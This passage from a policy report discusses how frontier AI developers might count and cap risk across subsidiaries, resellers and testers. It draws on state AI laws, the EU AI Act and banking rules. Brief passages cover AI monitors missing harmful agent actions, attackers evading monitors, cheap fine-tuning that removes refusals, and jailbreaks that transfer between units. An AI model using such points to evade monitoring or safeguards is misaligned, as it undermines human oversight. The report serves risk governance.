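The main safety duty falls only on the large frontier developer, which must publish a framework for its own frontier models and comply with it. In the example, the retailer's revenue makes the laboratory subject to the stricter rules, but neither the retailer nor its other subsidiaries have to adopt a framework. An affiliate that trained a frontier model would also be a large frontier developer, because the group's revenue would count towards its size. The gap therefore concerns affiliates that install, adapt or sell someone else's model.

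SB 53 is also unclear about which rules apply when a developer gives a model to a sister company. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a "third party" but does not define that term. If the sister company is a third party, the developer must publish a transparency report when it hands over a new model. If not, the sister company's work might count as the developer's internal use, which the framework must also address. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A group policy can avoid the ambiguity by covering the sister company by name.

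Sharing a model with outside testers does not trigger a transparency report, because giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Developers need to share models for testing before release, and a report at that stage would often be premature. But testers may receive versions with fewer safeguards than any public version, so a group-wide limit cannot include the same exception.

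New York's governor signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment replaced a test of spending on computing power with California's revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, whose framework duty begins in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical".

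As enacted, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a "person" to include a joint venture or a group acting in concert. A joint venture that trained its own frontier model would therefore have its own duties. A state attorney general might also argue that several companies that trained a model together are one developer, though neither act specifies how closely they would have to cooperate. The annual audit required in Illinois must cover how the developer's internal controls apply to its employees and contractors, but the act does not extend the audit to affiliates.

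From 2027, both states also require large frontier developers to file statements about their owners. A privately held developer must name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must name only those with 50% or more. Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google if it had stayed private. As a listed company it can leave both out, although its share-sale documents already disclose their stakes. A group-wide limit needs a list of the companies a developer owns, funds or supplies, but neither state requires one.

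### Buyers and companies that modify a model

Under the original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a buyer that received full intellectual property rights to a model, with the seller keeping none, took over the developer's duties. The amended act dropped this clause. If a company now buys all of a developer's shares, the developer still exists and keeps its duties. If the company buys only the model, a literal reading of the definition of a developer would exclude it because it has not trained anything.

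New York and Illinois require a new ownership statement when a frontier model changes owner, and both can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating one without a required statement. These rules might apply to some buyers, but they would not require them to adopt a safety framework. A group could try to avoid that requirement by moving a finished model to a sister company that had not trained any models. A court might reject this tactic, but neither state's act specifically addresses it.

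The amendment also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The original bill covered a distilled model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. The amended act counts only computing operations, so a subsidiary could distil a model with much of the larger model's ability and stay well below 10²⁶ operations.

Companies that work only with another developer's model are mostly outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act. Further training is a harder case, but New York's definition depends on the computing power the company itself used, which suggests that a company making small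 changes to a purchased model would also be outside.

The European Union's AI Act goes further with companies that modify models. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, fall on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that a company that cannot know or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for the rest.

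A company that modifies a model beyond the threshold normally has duties only for its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original provider may also still have to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

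Few installation businesses would cross the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁶, which is also California's threshold for a new frontier model. Connecting the model to a hospital's records requires no training, and training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Slaughter and May describe the one-third figure as indicative, since the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator might therefore treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little computing power, but a parent company should not rely on that.

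According to Freshfields, when several companies develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but sometimes it is the consortium. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk throughout their own organisations. A developer's signature does not by itself commit its investors, resellers or installers.

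EU law uses corporate groups to decide who supervises a product. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model inside it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including law enforcement, border management and some financial institutions. Two nearly identical systems could have different supervisors if a subsidiary of the model's developer built one and an independent partner built the other. The amendments let one regulator oversee part of a corporate group, but they don't limit the group's total risk.

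### Access to dangerous capabilities

An access test starts with what could cause the harm, then identifies everyone who can use it. A policy should have separate entries for three kinds of access.

- Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model, or retrain it, on their own computers, and the developer has no reliable way to take the copy back.
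- An unrestricted version lacks some of the filters and refusals of the public product. Testers may need one to find out what the model can do, and selected customers may get one for work such as computer security.
- A tool-using agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or making payments. The risk depends heavily on what an installer connects it to.

This test covers cloud companies, testers and installers regardless of who owns them. It would also have given the same result for Tomoro, the consultancy that OpenAI agreed to buy, before and after the purchase.

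The access test misses a start-up that the developer funds but does not give access to its technology. If the start-up builds a dangerous model of its own, the developer's money has added to the risk. A unit could also escape the test by passing its access to a subcontractor, or by distilling the model and using the copy, so the policy would need to cover both.

An access test with too low a threshold would include every customer with a password. A developer could exclude ordinary use of the public product and include anyone who holds the model weights, can switch off a safeguard, or runs agents with powers above a stated level. Staff can grant such access in minutes, so the list should come from the systems that record permissions, because a legal department's chart of subsidiaries would soon be out of date. The test is based on how AI models can cause harm, but evidence is lacking on how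 well it works as a boundary for a whole group.

### Likely rescue by the parent

Bank regulators developed the rescue test after the 2008 crisis. In 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published guidelines on step-in risk. This is the risk that a bank will support a struggling entity outside its consolidated accounts when no contract requires it to, or will give more support than a contract requires.

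Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, did this in June 2007. Its asset management business ran two hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities. When lenders demanded more collateral, Bear Stearns had no legal duty to lend to the funds, but it offered one of them, the High-Grade Structured Credit Strategies Fund, up to $3.2 billion and eventually lent about $1.6 billion. It did not offer the same support to the second fund, which had borrowed more heavily. Both funds filed for bankruptcy at the end of July.

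Outside investors had supplied most of the funds' capital, so a majority-ownership test would have excluded the funds. A control test might have included them, since a Bear Stearns subsidiary managed the funds' investments. Neither test would have predicted that the bank would rescue one fund and leave the other. Estimates of step-in risk are judgements about how managers will behave under pressure and can easily be wrong.

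The Basel guidelines set out a procedure for making that judgement. A bank first lists the entities outside its accounts that it sponsors, invests in or has other significant ties to. It can set aside those too small to matter and those that the law prevents it from supporting. It then checks the rest for warning signs, such as using the bank's brand, having received its support before or having investors who expect the bank to cover their losses. Finally, it estimates the possible cost, chooses a response such as holding more cash or including the entity in its stress tests, and reports the results to its supervisor. The guidelines impose no automatic capital charge.

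An AI developer could use the same procedure with a few changes. Ode with Anthropic carries Anthropic's name, which would be a warning sign of step-in risk. OpenAI has reportedly guaranteed a return to the Deployment Company's investors. That guarantee is a contractual debt, so it belongs with OpenAI's ordinary obligations, and step-in risk covers only what OpenAI might pay beyond it. A developer might also support a unit by providing engineers or computing power, or by publicly defending the unit's conduct.

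The rescue test measures danger to the parent, not to the public. A developer might be willing to abandon a small reseller that had given criminals a hacking tool, and the test would leave that reseller out. A unit could also appear safer by taking a different name and signing a contract that rules out support. Such a contract is only partly reassuring, because Bear Stearns stepped in when no contract required it.

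### The tests applied to five units

The table takes the point of view of the developer that owns, funds or supplies the unit.

| Unit | Majority ownership | Corporate control | Access | Likely rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled subsidiary**, such as OpenAI Deployment Company | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes | Yes, when it installs powerful agents | Very likely |
| **Standalone venture**, such as Ode | Unknown to outsiders | Unknown to outsiders | Yes, when it installs powerful agents | Likely, because of the shared name |
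| **Minority stake** in a start-up | No | Usually no, but vetoes or special votes could change this | Only if the start-up receives weights, unrestricted versions or powerful agents | Possible, if the stake is large or well known |
| **Cloud reseller** | No | No | Yes, if it holds the weights or can change safeguards | Unlikely, though the developer may depend on its sales |
| **Outside tester** | No | No | Yes, if it tests unrestricted versions or powerful agents | Unlikely |

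Access is the only test likely to cover the reseller and the tester. It may also be the only test an outsider could apply to Ode with much confidence. None of the five units would have its own framework duty under the three state laws merely because it is linked to the developer. Amazon and Google, which resell Claude, could still have duties for frontier models they train themselves.

### The case against a wide boundary

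Including a company in a limit does not give the parent any power over it. Amazon could count Anthropic under a group-wide limit, but it could not use its non-voting shares to make Anthropic delay a model. A developer with 5% of a start-up is in much the same position. If the start-up's risk grew, the investor could stay under its limit by reducing its own activities or selling the stake. A sale would lower the risk counted under the limit without changing what the start-up does.

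Competition law gives investors a reason not to ask for more power. In the United States, the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, and merger rules are less strict for passive investors. British regulators can examine a deal in which an investor gains "material influence" over a company, even without a majority of its shares. In November 2024 they decided that Google had not acquired such influence over Anthropic. A right to veto Anthropic's releases on safety grounds could have made that conclusion harder to reach. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators in several countries were examining the partnership.

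Regulators have good reason to worry that a company could use a safety veto to hold back a rival's product. Narrower rights raise less concern. For example, an investor could make its investment conditional on the start-up adopting a published safety policy, or have an independent assessor report whether the start-up complies, without seeing its product plans. Lawyers would still need to check the terms, especially if the two companies compete directly.

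A very wide boundary would also be hard to maintain. If OpenAI counted every business sponsored by its Deployment Company's partners as an affiliated unit, the list would have more than 2,000 names. Staff would spend much of their time on companies that use AI for tasks like sorting invoices, and might overlook the few with access to something dangerous.

These objections apply mainly to giving orders. A parent can estimate the risk from a unit that it cannot command, so the policy should keep two lists. The first would name every unit whose risk counts toward the total. These would be chosen mainly by access, with funded companies and companies the parent would likely rescue added where they matter. The second would name the units that the parent can order to stop, based on control and the terms of its contracts. When the parent decides how much risk to take on itself, it must allow for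 the risk from units that appear only on the first list.

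## Measuring the same risk across units

Once a developer has listed the units whose risk counts toward the total, it has to add up what they report. Suppose one unit reports 40 customers, another reports blocking 300 dangerous requests last month, and a third reports that its risk is "moderate". The developer cannot add these together or tell whether the total risk is rising. Two units can also use the same word for different things. If one counts every running copy of a model as an agent and another counts each customer's whole installation as one agent, the sum of their figures means very little.

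Shared definitions also prevent double counting. Suppose Ode installs Claude at a hospital that buys the model through Amazon's cloud service. Ode and Amazon could each report the hospital's use, and Anthropic would count it twice unless both identified the customer the same way.

A group-wide limit caps one risk at a time, so the parent does not need a single number for every kind of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks might be over five years. It covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. Comparing those areas would require deciding, for example, how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression. The parent can avoid most of these comparisons, but a single cyberattack can still cause both deaths and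 financial losses.

### What regulators expect of banks

Many other banks had the same trouble adding up their risks as UBS and Citigroup, and the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) address it. Bankers usually call them BCBS 239. Eleven of the principles apply to banks and three to their supervisors. Banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system had to comply first, by January 2016.

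Under the principles, a bank should define its terms in a common "dictionary" and use the same identifiers for customers and legal entities throughout the group. Its totals should cover every material exposure, including those off its balance sheet, and it should be able to break them down by business line, legal entity and region. It should be able to produce these totals however its subsidiaries are organized. In a crisis, it may need some of these figures within the day.

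The principles let a bank use more than one measure for its risks, but it has to explain how it calculates each total. Its managers and directors should know what the total leaves out, such as a subsidiary that does not report. Before a large acquisition, the board should also consider whether the bank can integrate the other company's risk data. An AI developer could likewise ask, before one of its units buys a consultancy, whether the consultancy can list its installations and each agent's permissions.

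Banks have found this difficult. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that supervisors assessed 31 of the largest banks on data from June 2022 and found only two that complied fully with every principle. There was no principle that all 31 fully met. Most banks were rated "largely" or "fully" compliant, and the previous report, in 2020, had found no bank that complied fully with every principle. But average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022, although closer inspection by supervisors may explain part of the decline.

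The Basel Committee attributed the slow progress largely to old, fragmented computer systems, manual work and a lack of attention from boards. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while still running repair programmes that would take years. Supervisors rarely used their strongest penalties, and some countries had never made the principles compulsory.

More recent documents describe similar problems but give no new count. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), mentions the difficulty of combining subsidiaries' data at the parent level. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), which oversees the euro area's largest banks, referred to "long-standing deficiencies" in their risk reporting. In November 2026, its review of 108 banks again found poor data, weak IT systems and too much reliance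 on manual work, Bentzien reported in *EZB* (2026).

An AI developer has some advantages over these banks. It is younger, and much of the use of its models passes through its own servers, where it can keep records in one format. But it has less information about models that run on a partner's computers, and it has to choose a common unit, whereas banks started with money.

### What an AI developer could count

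The capability tests that developers already run cannot serve as the common measure. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that a model's capabilities indicate risk but do not measure it. A model gets the same score on a hacking test whether one unit offers it to ten people or twenty units offer it to millions, and a measure of exposure has to reflect that difference.

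People who have access with reduced safeguards are fairly easy to count, because someone has to give them permission. But 200 people may share an account in one company's name, and one person can run thousands of agents. A careful security engineer and someone who would sell the access each add one to the count. The count also omits anyone who has found a way around the public product's safeguards.

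Agent-hours with internet access measure how much opportunity a model has to affect outside systems. One agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so 100 agents running for ten hours make 1,000 agent-hours. But an hour spent comparing hotel prices counts as much as an hour inside a bank's network. Agent-hours also fall by half if a new version of the model does the same work in half the time, even though the agents take just as many actions.

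The number of sites that hold model weights matters because a thief has to break into only one. But ten well-guarded data centres may be safer than one badly guarded server. The count also doesn't measure how much people use the model at each site, and it becomes unreliable after a theft, since the developer may not know that another copy exists.

The estimated yearly probability of a severe incident comes closest to measuring the risk itself. Every unit would need the same definition of "severe", such as a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Each unit's managers would probably supply much of the information behind its estimate, and they would have a reason to keep the figure low. Any such estimate also rests on thin evidence.

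Evidence is lacking on how well any of these measures works across a developer's group. An auditor could check the first three against permission records, server logs and inventories. The auditor could also review the reasoning behind a probability, but would have no record to check the probability against.

### Independent and shared failures

Even if every unit estimated its probability correctly, the parent could not simply add the estimates. In a hypothetical example, five units each have a 1% chance of a severe incident in a year, and each incident would do equal harm.

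Each of the five units has a 99% chance of getting through the year without an incident. If the units fail independently, so that an incident at one doesn't change the chance of an incident at another, the chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The chance of at least one incident is therefore about 4.9%.

Now suppose the only danger is a flaw that all five units share, and it causes incidents in all of them or in none. The chance of any incident is then just 1%, but the harm is five times as great when it happens. The table also includes an intermediate case, where about half of each unit's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest from its own mistakes.

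| | Independent failures | About half shared | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of at least one incident** | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| **Chance of incidents at all five units** | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| **Average number of incidents a year** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shared flaw would look like the safest of the three arrangements to a parent that considered only the chance of at least one incident, and no different from the others to one that considered only the average. A parent has to estimate how large the harm could be, as well as how likely it is, to see the danger of five incidents at once. Together they could do more than five times the harm of one. If the units' systems failed at five hospitals in the same city, for instance, the hospitals could not send patients to one another.

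Units that run the same model resemble the shared-flaw case because they all use the same weights. If the model learned a dangerous behavior in training, every copy has it, and a prompt that gets around the safeguards at one unit has a good chance of working at the others. An update can also introduce a new flaw at all of them on the same day. But each installer adds its own filters and connects the model to different tools, so a flaw that makes an agent misuse payment software does no harm at a unit whose agents cannot make payments. The shared portion of the risk therefore probably lies between the two extremes. Rating agencies misjudged how much of the risk was shared among mortgages, and evidence is lacking on how much is shared among AI units.

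The Basel Committee expects a bank to know its total exposure to each large corporate borrower, because several departments may have lent to the same company. An AI developer could do the same for each version of a model by adding up the agent-hours that depend on it across all units. It could keep similar totals for other things that units share, such as a monitoring program or a login system. The developer could then see how much could go wrong at once without having to estimate how likely that was.

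### Gross and net exposure

Gross exposure is the amount of risk before counting safeguards, and net exposure is the amount left after counting them. UBS reported only net figures. An AI developer that did the same could put too much trust in a monitor, a program that checks what agents do and blocks harmful actions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group's units run 100,000 agent sessions a day and that the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. The gross figure is 100,000 sessions, and the net figure is 1% of that, or 1,000. If the monitor actually catches only 90%, the net figure is 10,000. An error of nine percentage points in the catch rate therefore changes the net figure tenfold but doesn't affect the gross figure.

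A net figure of 1,000 means that the group has about as much risk as it would from 1,000 unmonitored sessions a day, not that 1,000 sessions a day cause harm. If agents attempt one harmful action in every 10,000 sessions, a group running 100,000 sessions a day will have about ten attempts a day. A monitor that catches 99% of them would miss about one every ten days, while a monitor that catches 90% would miss about one a day.

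A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops. A hundred planted actions would usually be enough to tell the two monitors apart, because one would miss about ten and the other about one. But attackers look for actions that a monitor does not recognise, so the true catch rate may be lower than the test result. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, one flaw could affect both.

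Net figures are useful for comparing units. Suppose that half the sessions run at a unit whose monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and half at a unit whose monitor catches 90%. The two units have the same gross figure, but their net figures are 500 and 5,000, so the second unit has about 91% of the group's net exposure. A parent with money to improve one monitor should spend it at the second unit.

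The gross figure is better suited to a ceiling because it shows how many sessions would have no protection if the monitor failed, and it does not depend on an estimate of the catch rate. But if the ceiling applied only to the gross figure, a unit that paid for a better monitor would not be allowed any more sessions, so it would have less reason to pay for one. A developer could cap the gross figure and also require each unit to keep its net figure below a lower level. That would reward better monitoring without letting an optimistic estimate of the catch rate remove the ceiling.

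### Estimating the probability of an incident

Researchers have begun to estimate probabilities for some AI risks. In a pilot study by Murray and colleagues, experts used models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate the chance of real attacks. For example, an expert who learns that a model can solve a particular task might raise the estimated chance of success at one step of an attack, creating malware, by 5%.

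*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops this approach further, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises the steps. Researchers choose representative scenarios, break each one into a sequence of events and estimate how the scenario would unfold without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates into an overall figure.

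In an invented example, criminals attempt 200 attacks of a certain kind a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual damage is 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million. If AI raises attempts to 250 and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $15 million, so AI has added $5 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and separates AI's effects on the number of attacks, their success and the choice of targets. The report warns against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation, partly because it used language models to produce estimates, which is still experimental. The figures describe the total risk added by AI in each scenario, so a parent would still have to work out how much of that risk came through each of its units.

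Many people doubt that such numbers are informative about the worst risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from frontier AI have never occurred and that nobody can list all the relevant events. If a developer adds up the risk from only the scenarios it has thought of, the total will be too low by an unknown amount. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that researchers have not properly explored how far expert judgement can make up for missing data on frontier AI.

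A clean safety record would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. If five independent units each have a 1% yearly chance of a severe incident, the group has about a 95% chance of a year without one. If each unit's chance is 10%, the group still has a 59% chance of a year without one. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance per unit was below 1%, a developer would need about 300 unit-years without an incident, or 60 years with five units. Units that share a model would provide even less evidence, because their records are not independent.

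*Dark Speculation* predicts that firms or regulators will have to quantify the risk anyway, and proposes repeated rounds in which people first imagine plausible catastrophes and then assign probabilities and losses to them. Even rough estimates can help a developer compare two ways of installing the same model, since many of the errors would affect both. They provide much weaker support for a claim that the whole group's risk is below some fixed percentage.

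A developer can also limit access and use without estimating any probabilities. It could let at most 500 people use a version with reduced safeguards, keep the weights at no more than four sites and cap the agent-hours that depend on any one model version. Choosing 500 instead of 5,000 still requires a rough judgement, which may be wrong, about how much harm each person could do. But people can agree on whether the count has passed 500 even if they disagree about the danger.

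## Setting the limit and dividing it among units

A developer that can add up its units' risk still has to decide how much risk to accept in total and how much to allow each unit. Banks have long made both decisions, so most of the evidence comes from them. The numbers for AI developers below are invented.

### From risk appetite to unit limits

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, described in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) how a bank can turn its board's general attitude to risk into limits for each part of the business. The bank first works out its risk capacity, the most risk it could take with its present resources before it broke its capital rules or failed its customers. It then chooses how much risk to take within that capacity, which is its risk appetite, and sets this out in a risk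 appetite statement, using numbers where it can and descriptions for things like damage to its reputation. Finally, it divides the total into limits for its business lines, subsidiaries and types of risk, and keeps comparing those limits with the risk it actually carries.

The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help draft the statement, and the board of directors approves it. The same executives translate it into limits for the units. The head of each unit must stay within the unit's limit and report breaches promptly. Some boards only "receive" or "note" a statement that executives have already approved. The Financial Stability Board observes that boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better.

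The executives can raise a unit's limit without raising the group's total by giving the unit room that another is not using, or by cutting risk elsewhere. Senior managers, and where appropriate the board, have to approve the change, so a unit cannot raise its own limit.

Risk capacity has no close equivalent at an AI developer. A bank's capital absorbs losses on its own loans, but if criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A developer that based its limit on what it could afford to pay would ignore any harm beyond that amount. A developer's board has to decide how much risk to impose on other people, and it cannot derive that limit from banking practice.

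### Hard and soft limits

A unit that reaches a hard limit cannot add exposure until its exposure falls or someone with the authority raises the limit. A unit that reaches a soft limit has to explain itself to managers, who decide whether it may continue. A warning level is a soft limit placed below a hard one. The Financial Stability Board expects executives to deal with exposures that are close to a limit as well as those above it, though it does not use the words "hard" and "soft".

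Soft limits fail when managers approve every exception, as managers at Citigroup often did, but hard limits work badly when they are applied to uncertain estimates. Suppose a unit is allowed at most a 0.7% yearly chance of a severe incident, and experts revise their estimate from 0.69% to 0.71%. A hard limit would halt the unit's growth even though nothing at the unit had changed, and its managers would learn to dispute the experts' estimates. A developer could instead set hard limits on things it can count, such as the number of people using a version with reduced safeguards, and treat the estimated probability as a soft limit.

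### The American limit on dealings with affiliates

Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1933, sets hard limits on a bank's dealings with its affiliates: 10% of the bank's capital for any one affiliate and 20% for all affiliates combined (Federal Reserve, *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates*). A bank with $10 billion in capital could lend up to $1 billion to one affiliate and $2 billion to all of them together. Guarantees and purchases of an affiliate's assets also count toward the limits, as does any part of a loan to an outsider that ends up with an affiliate. Most of the lending requires collateral worth between 100% and 130% of the loan.

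In *Statement on Request from Morgan Stanley*, Cook (2026) says the limit is meant to protect banks from their riskiest affiliates and to stop those affiliates from benefiting from a subsidy intended for banks. American banks can borrow cheaply from depositors because a federal fund insures the deposits. Without a limit, a bank could pass that cheap money to a trading company in the same group.

The individual ceilings can add up to more than the total limit. A bank with five affiliates could lend 10% of its capital to any of them, but only two could borrow that much at once. This is flexible because the bank need not decide in advance which affiliates will need the money. But the bank has to know how much it has already lent to all its affiliates before every deal, and an affiliate that asks late may get nothing.

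Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation W, which implements the law, a bank that crosses the limit may make no new covered deals but can keep its existing ones (Omarova, 2011, *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank*). An AI developer that copied this rule would stop new installations but leave existing ones running. If customers then used those more heavily, exposure would keep rising.

When the Federal Reserve issued Regulation W in 2002, the rule also left out most derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. The law now counts them to the extent that they expose the bank to an affiliate's failure to pay.

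### How regulators waived the limit

The largest gaps came from exemptions. In August 2007, as the market for mortgage securities seized up, the Federal Reserve allowed Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to lend up to $25 billion each to their securities affiliates. Each exemption was far above the usual limit of 10% of the bank's capital, but below 30%. Within two months, exemptions for Deutsche Bank, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland brought the total to $118 billion, though the banks may not have used all of it. The exemptions were temporary but lasted until March 2010.

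The Federal Reserve argued that the affiliates would pass the money on to other firms that could not borrow, which would benefit the public. Omarova replies that the loans also propped up the affiliates and shifted the dangers of risky securities to insured banks, which the law was supposed to prevent. She argues that if regulators will always lift the limit in a crisis, tightening its details will not keep it in force, and firms that expect a waiver have less reason to be careful. Her argument does not show that regulators should have refused the exemptions, because a collapse of the securities firms might have cost more than the exemptions did.

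An AI developer could face a similar choice during a large cyberattack, when defenders might need an unrestricted model at more sites than the limit allows. The board could decide beforehand who may grant an exception, how large it can be and on what date it ends.

Regulators have also granted exemptions in calm times. In 2006 they let Citigroup move subprime mortgage assets from an affiliate into its insured bank. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency later acknowledged that the move had increased the bank's losses, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

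Warren was objecting to a newer exemption. American Banker's *Fed narrowly approves Morgan Stanley plan for German arm* reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 4–3 in March 2026 to let Morgan Stanley's insured bank take over the group's main European trading company. The bank had about $253 billion in assets, according to the OCC (2026), and the trading company had more than $85 billion. The takeover needed an exemption because it exceeded both the 10% and the 20% limits. Future dealings between the two generally will not need one, because Section 23A does not treat most of a bank's own subsidiaries as affiliates.

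Barr (2026), who voted against the exemption, called it the largest of its kind outside a financial crisis and warned that other banks might use it as a precedent to move more than $1.5 trillion of foreign business under their insured banks. He also noted that in late 2025 Federal Reserve staff had approved, without a board vote, an exemption that let the same bank take over a derivatives business. He said the two transactions together amounted to several times the bank's capital.

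Among the supporters, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, noted that the law had for decades allowed American banks to own foreign securities businesses, within limits. The Federal Reserve's findings letter (2026) requires Morgan Stanley, for two years, either to pay the bank the value of any transferred assets that go bad or to buy them back. The bank must also stay well capitalised. The two-year commitment protects the bank from assets that deteriorate soon after the move, but not from losses on business the trading company does later.

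A developer's limit could have the same weakness if it covered only what the laboratory supplied to sister companies. If a sister company merged into the laboratory, the models supplied to it would no longer count towards the limit, although the same people would still be using them. A ceiling on the group's total exposure would not change with the merger. Barr's point about the 2025 exemption also suggests that a developer should add up its exceptions. If staff can approve small ones separately, the board may never vote on their combined size.

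### The Basel limit on large exposures

Section 23A covers a bank's dealings with its own affiliates, while the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* limits how much a bank can lose if one outside borrower suddenly fails. The limit is 25% of Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, or 15% for exposures between the largest global banks. Banks must compare the whole group's exposure with the whole group's capital, and the standard also applies at each tier within the group.

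The standard treats connected borrowers as a single borrower. Two companies are connected if one controls the other, or if trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to pay. For example, a company that gets half its revenue from another may be connected to it even if they have no common owner. A bank with $10 billion in Tier 1 capital could lend at most $2.5 billion to the pair. Without this rule, the bank could lend $2.5 billion to each and lose $5 billion if both failed.

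The standard also gives supervisors early warning by requiring a bank to report every exposure of 10% of its capital or more. That threshold is 40% of the usual limit. The bank must report any breach of the limit immediately and correct it quickly.

If a guarantee reduces a bank's recorded exposure to a borrower, the bank must record an exposure to the guarantor instead. This rule would have made it easier to see how much UBS and Citigroup depended on each of their insurers, whose own finances depended on the mortgage market. If several units of an AI developer share a monitoring program that lowers their recorded risk, the developer could likewise record how much they depend on that program.

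Supervisors find the large-exposure limit difficult to enforce. They have to judge case by case whether borrowers are connected and whether an exposure should get special treatment, and practice varies widely between countries, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. A bank that overlooks a connection can appear to comply with the limit while carrying twice the permitted risk. Loans to governments are exempt, so the limit does not stop a bank from lending too much to its own state.

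### Dividing 2% among five units

Consider again a group of five units that each have a 1% chance of a severe incident in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one incident is about 4.9%. Suppose the board limits this chance to 2%.

With equal shares, each of the five units is allowed a chance *p* such that 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.02, which gives about 0.40%. Every unit would have to cut its risk by 60%. Equal shares are simple, but a unit that needs only 0.1% gets an allowance it cannot fully use, while another has to give up valuable work.

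The board could instead allow the units 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, which add up to 1.8% and leave 0.2% in reserve. If the units are independent, the exact chance of at least one incident is 1.79%. Adding the allowances overestimates the risk slightly in this case, and by much more if the units share flaws, so it is a cautious way to check the total against the limit.

But the 2% limit does not restrict how many units fail at once. If all the units shared one flaw, each could have a 2% chance of an incident and the group would still meet its limit. The board therefore also needs a cap on the agent-hours that depend on one model version.

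A good candidate for the largest share of the limit is a unit whose work does a lot of good relative to its risk and would be expensive to make safer. The unit with the most revenue should not get the largest share automatically. An outside tester may earn the developer nothing, but it can find flaws that threaten every other unit, so cutting its access could increase the group's risk. A unit that could halve its risk with a cheap safeguard should install the safeguard before asking for a larger share.

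The parent also has to allow for units it cannot control. If an independent reseller adds 0.5%, the parent has to subtract that from the group's 2% limit first, then divide the remaining 1.5% among the units it can control.

### When a unit joins or a new model arrives

If the group buys a consultancy whose installations carry a risk of 0.3%, the reserve covers 0.2%. Before the purchase closes, the group has to take the other 0.1% from an existing unit's share or add safeguards at the consultancy that reduce its risk by that much. The Financial Stability Board wants boards to consider risk appetite when they discuss mergers. If the consultancy was already on the developer's list as a deployment partner, the purchase adds nothing to the total. The consultancy keeps its existing share, and the parent gains the power to give it orders.

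A new model is harder to fit within the limit because it can raise every unit's risk at once. The table shows the effect of a model that increases each unit's risk by 50%.

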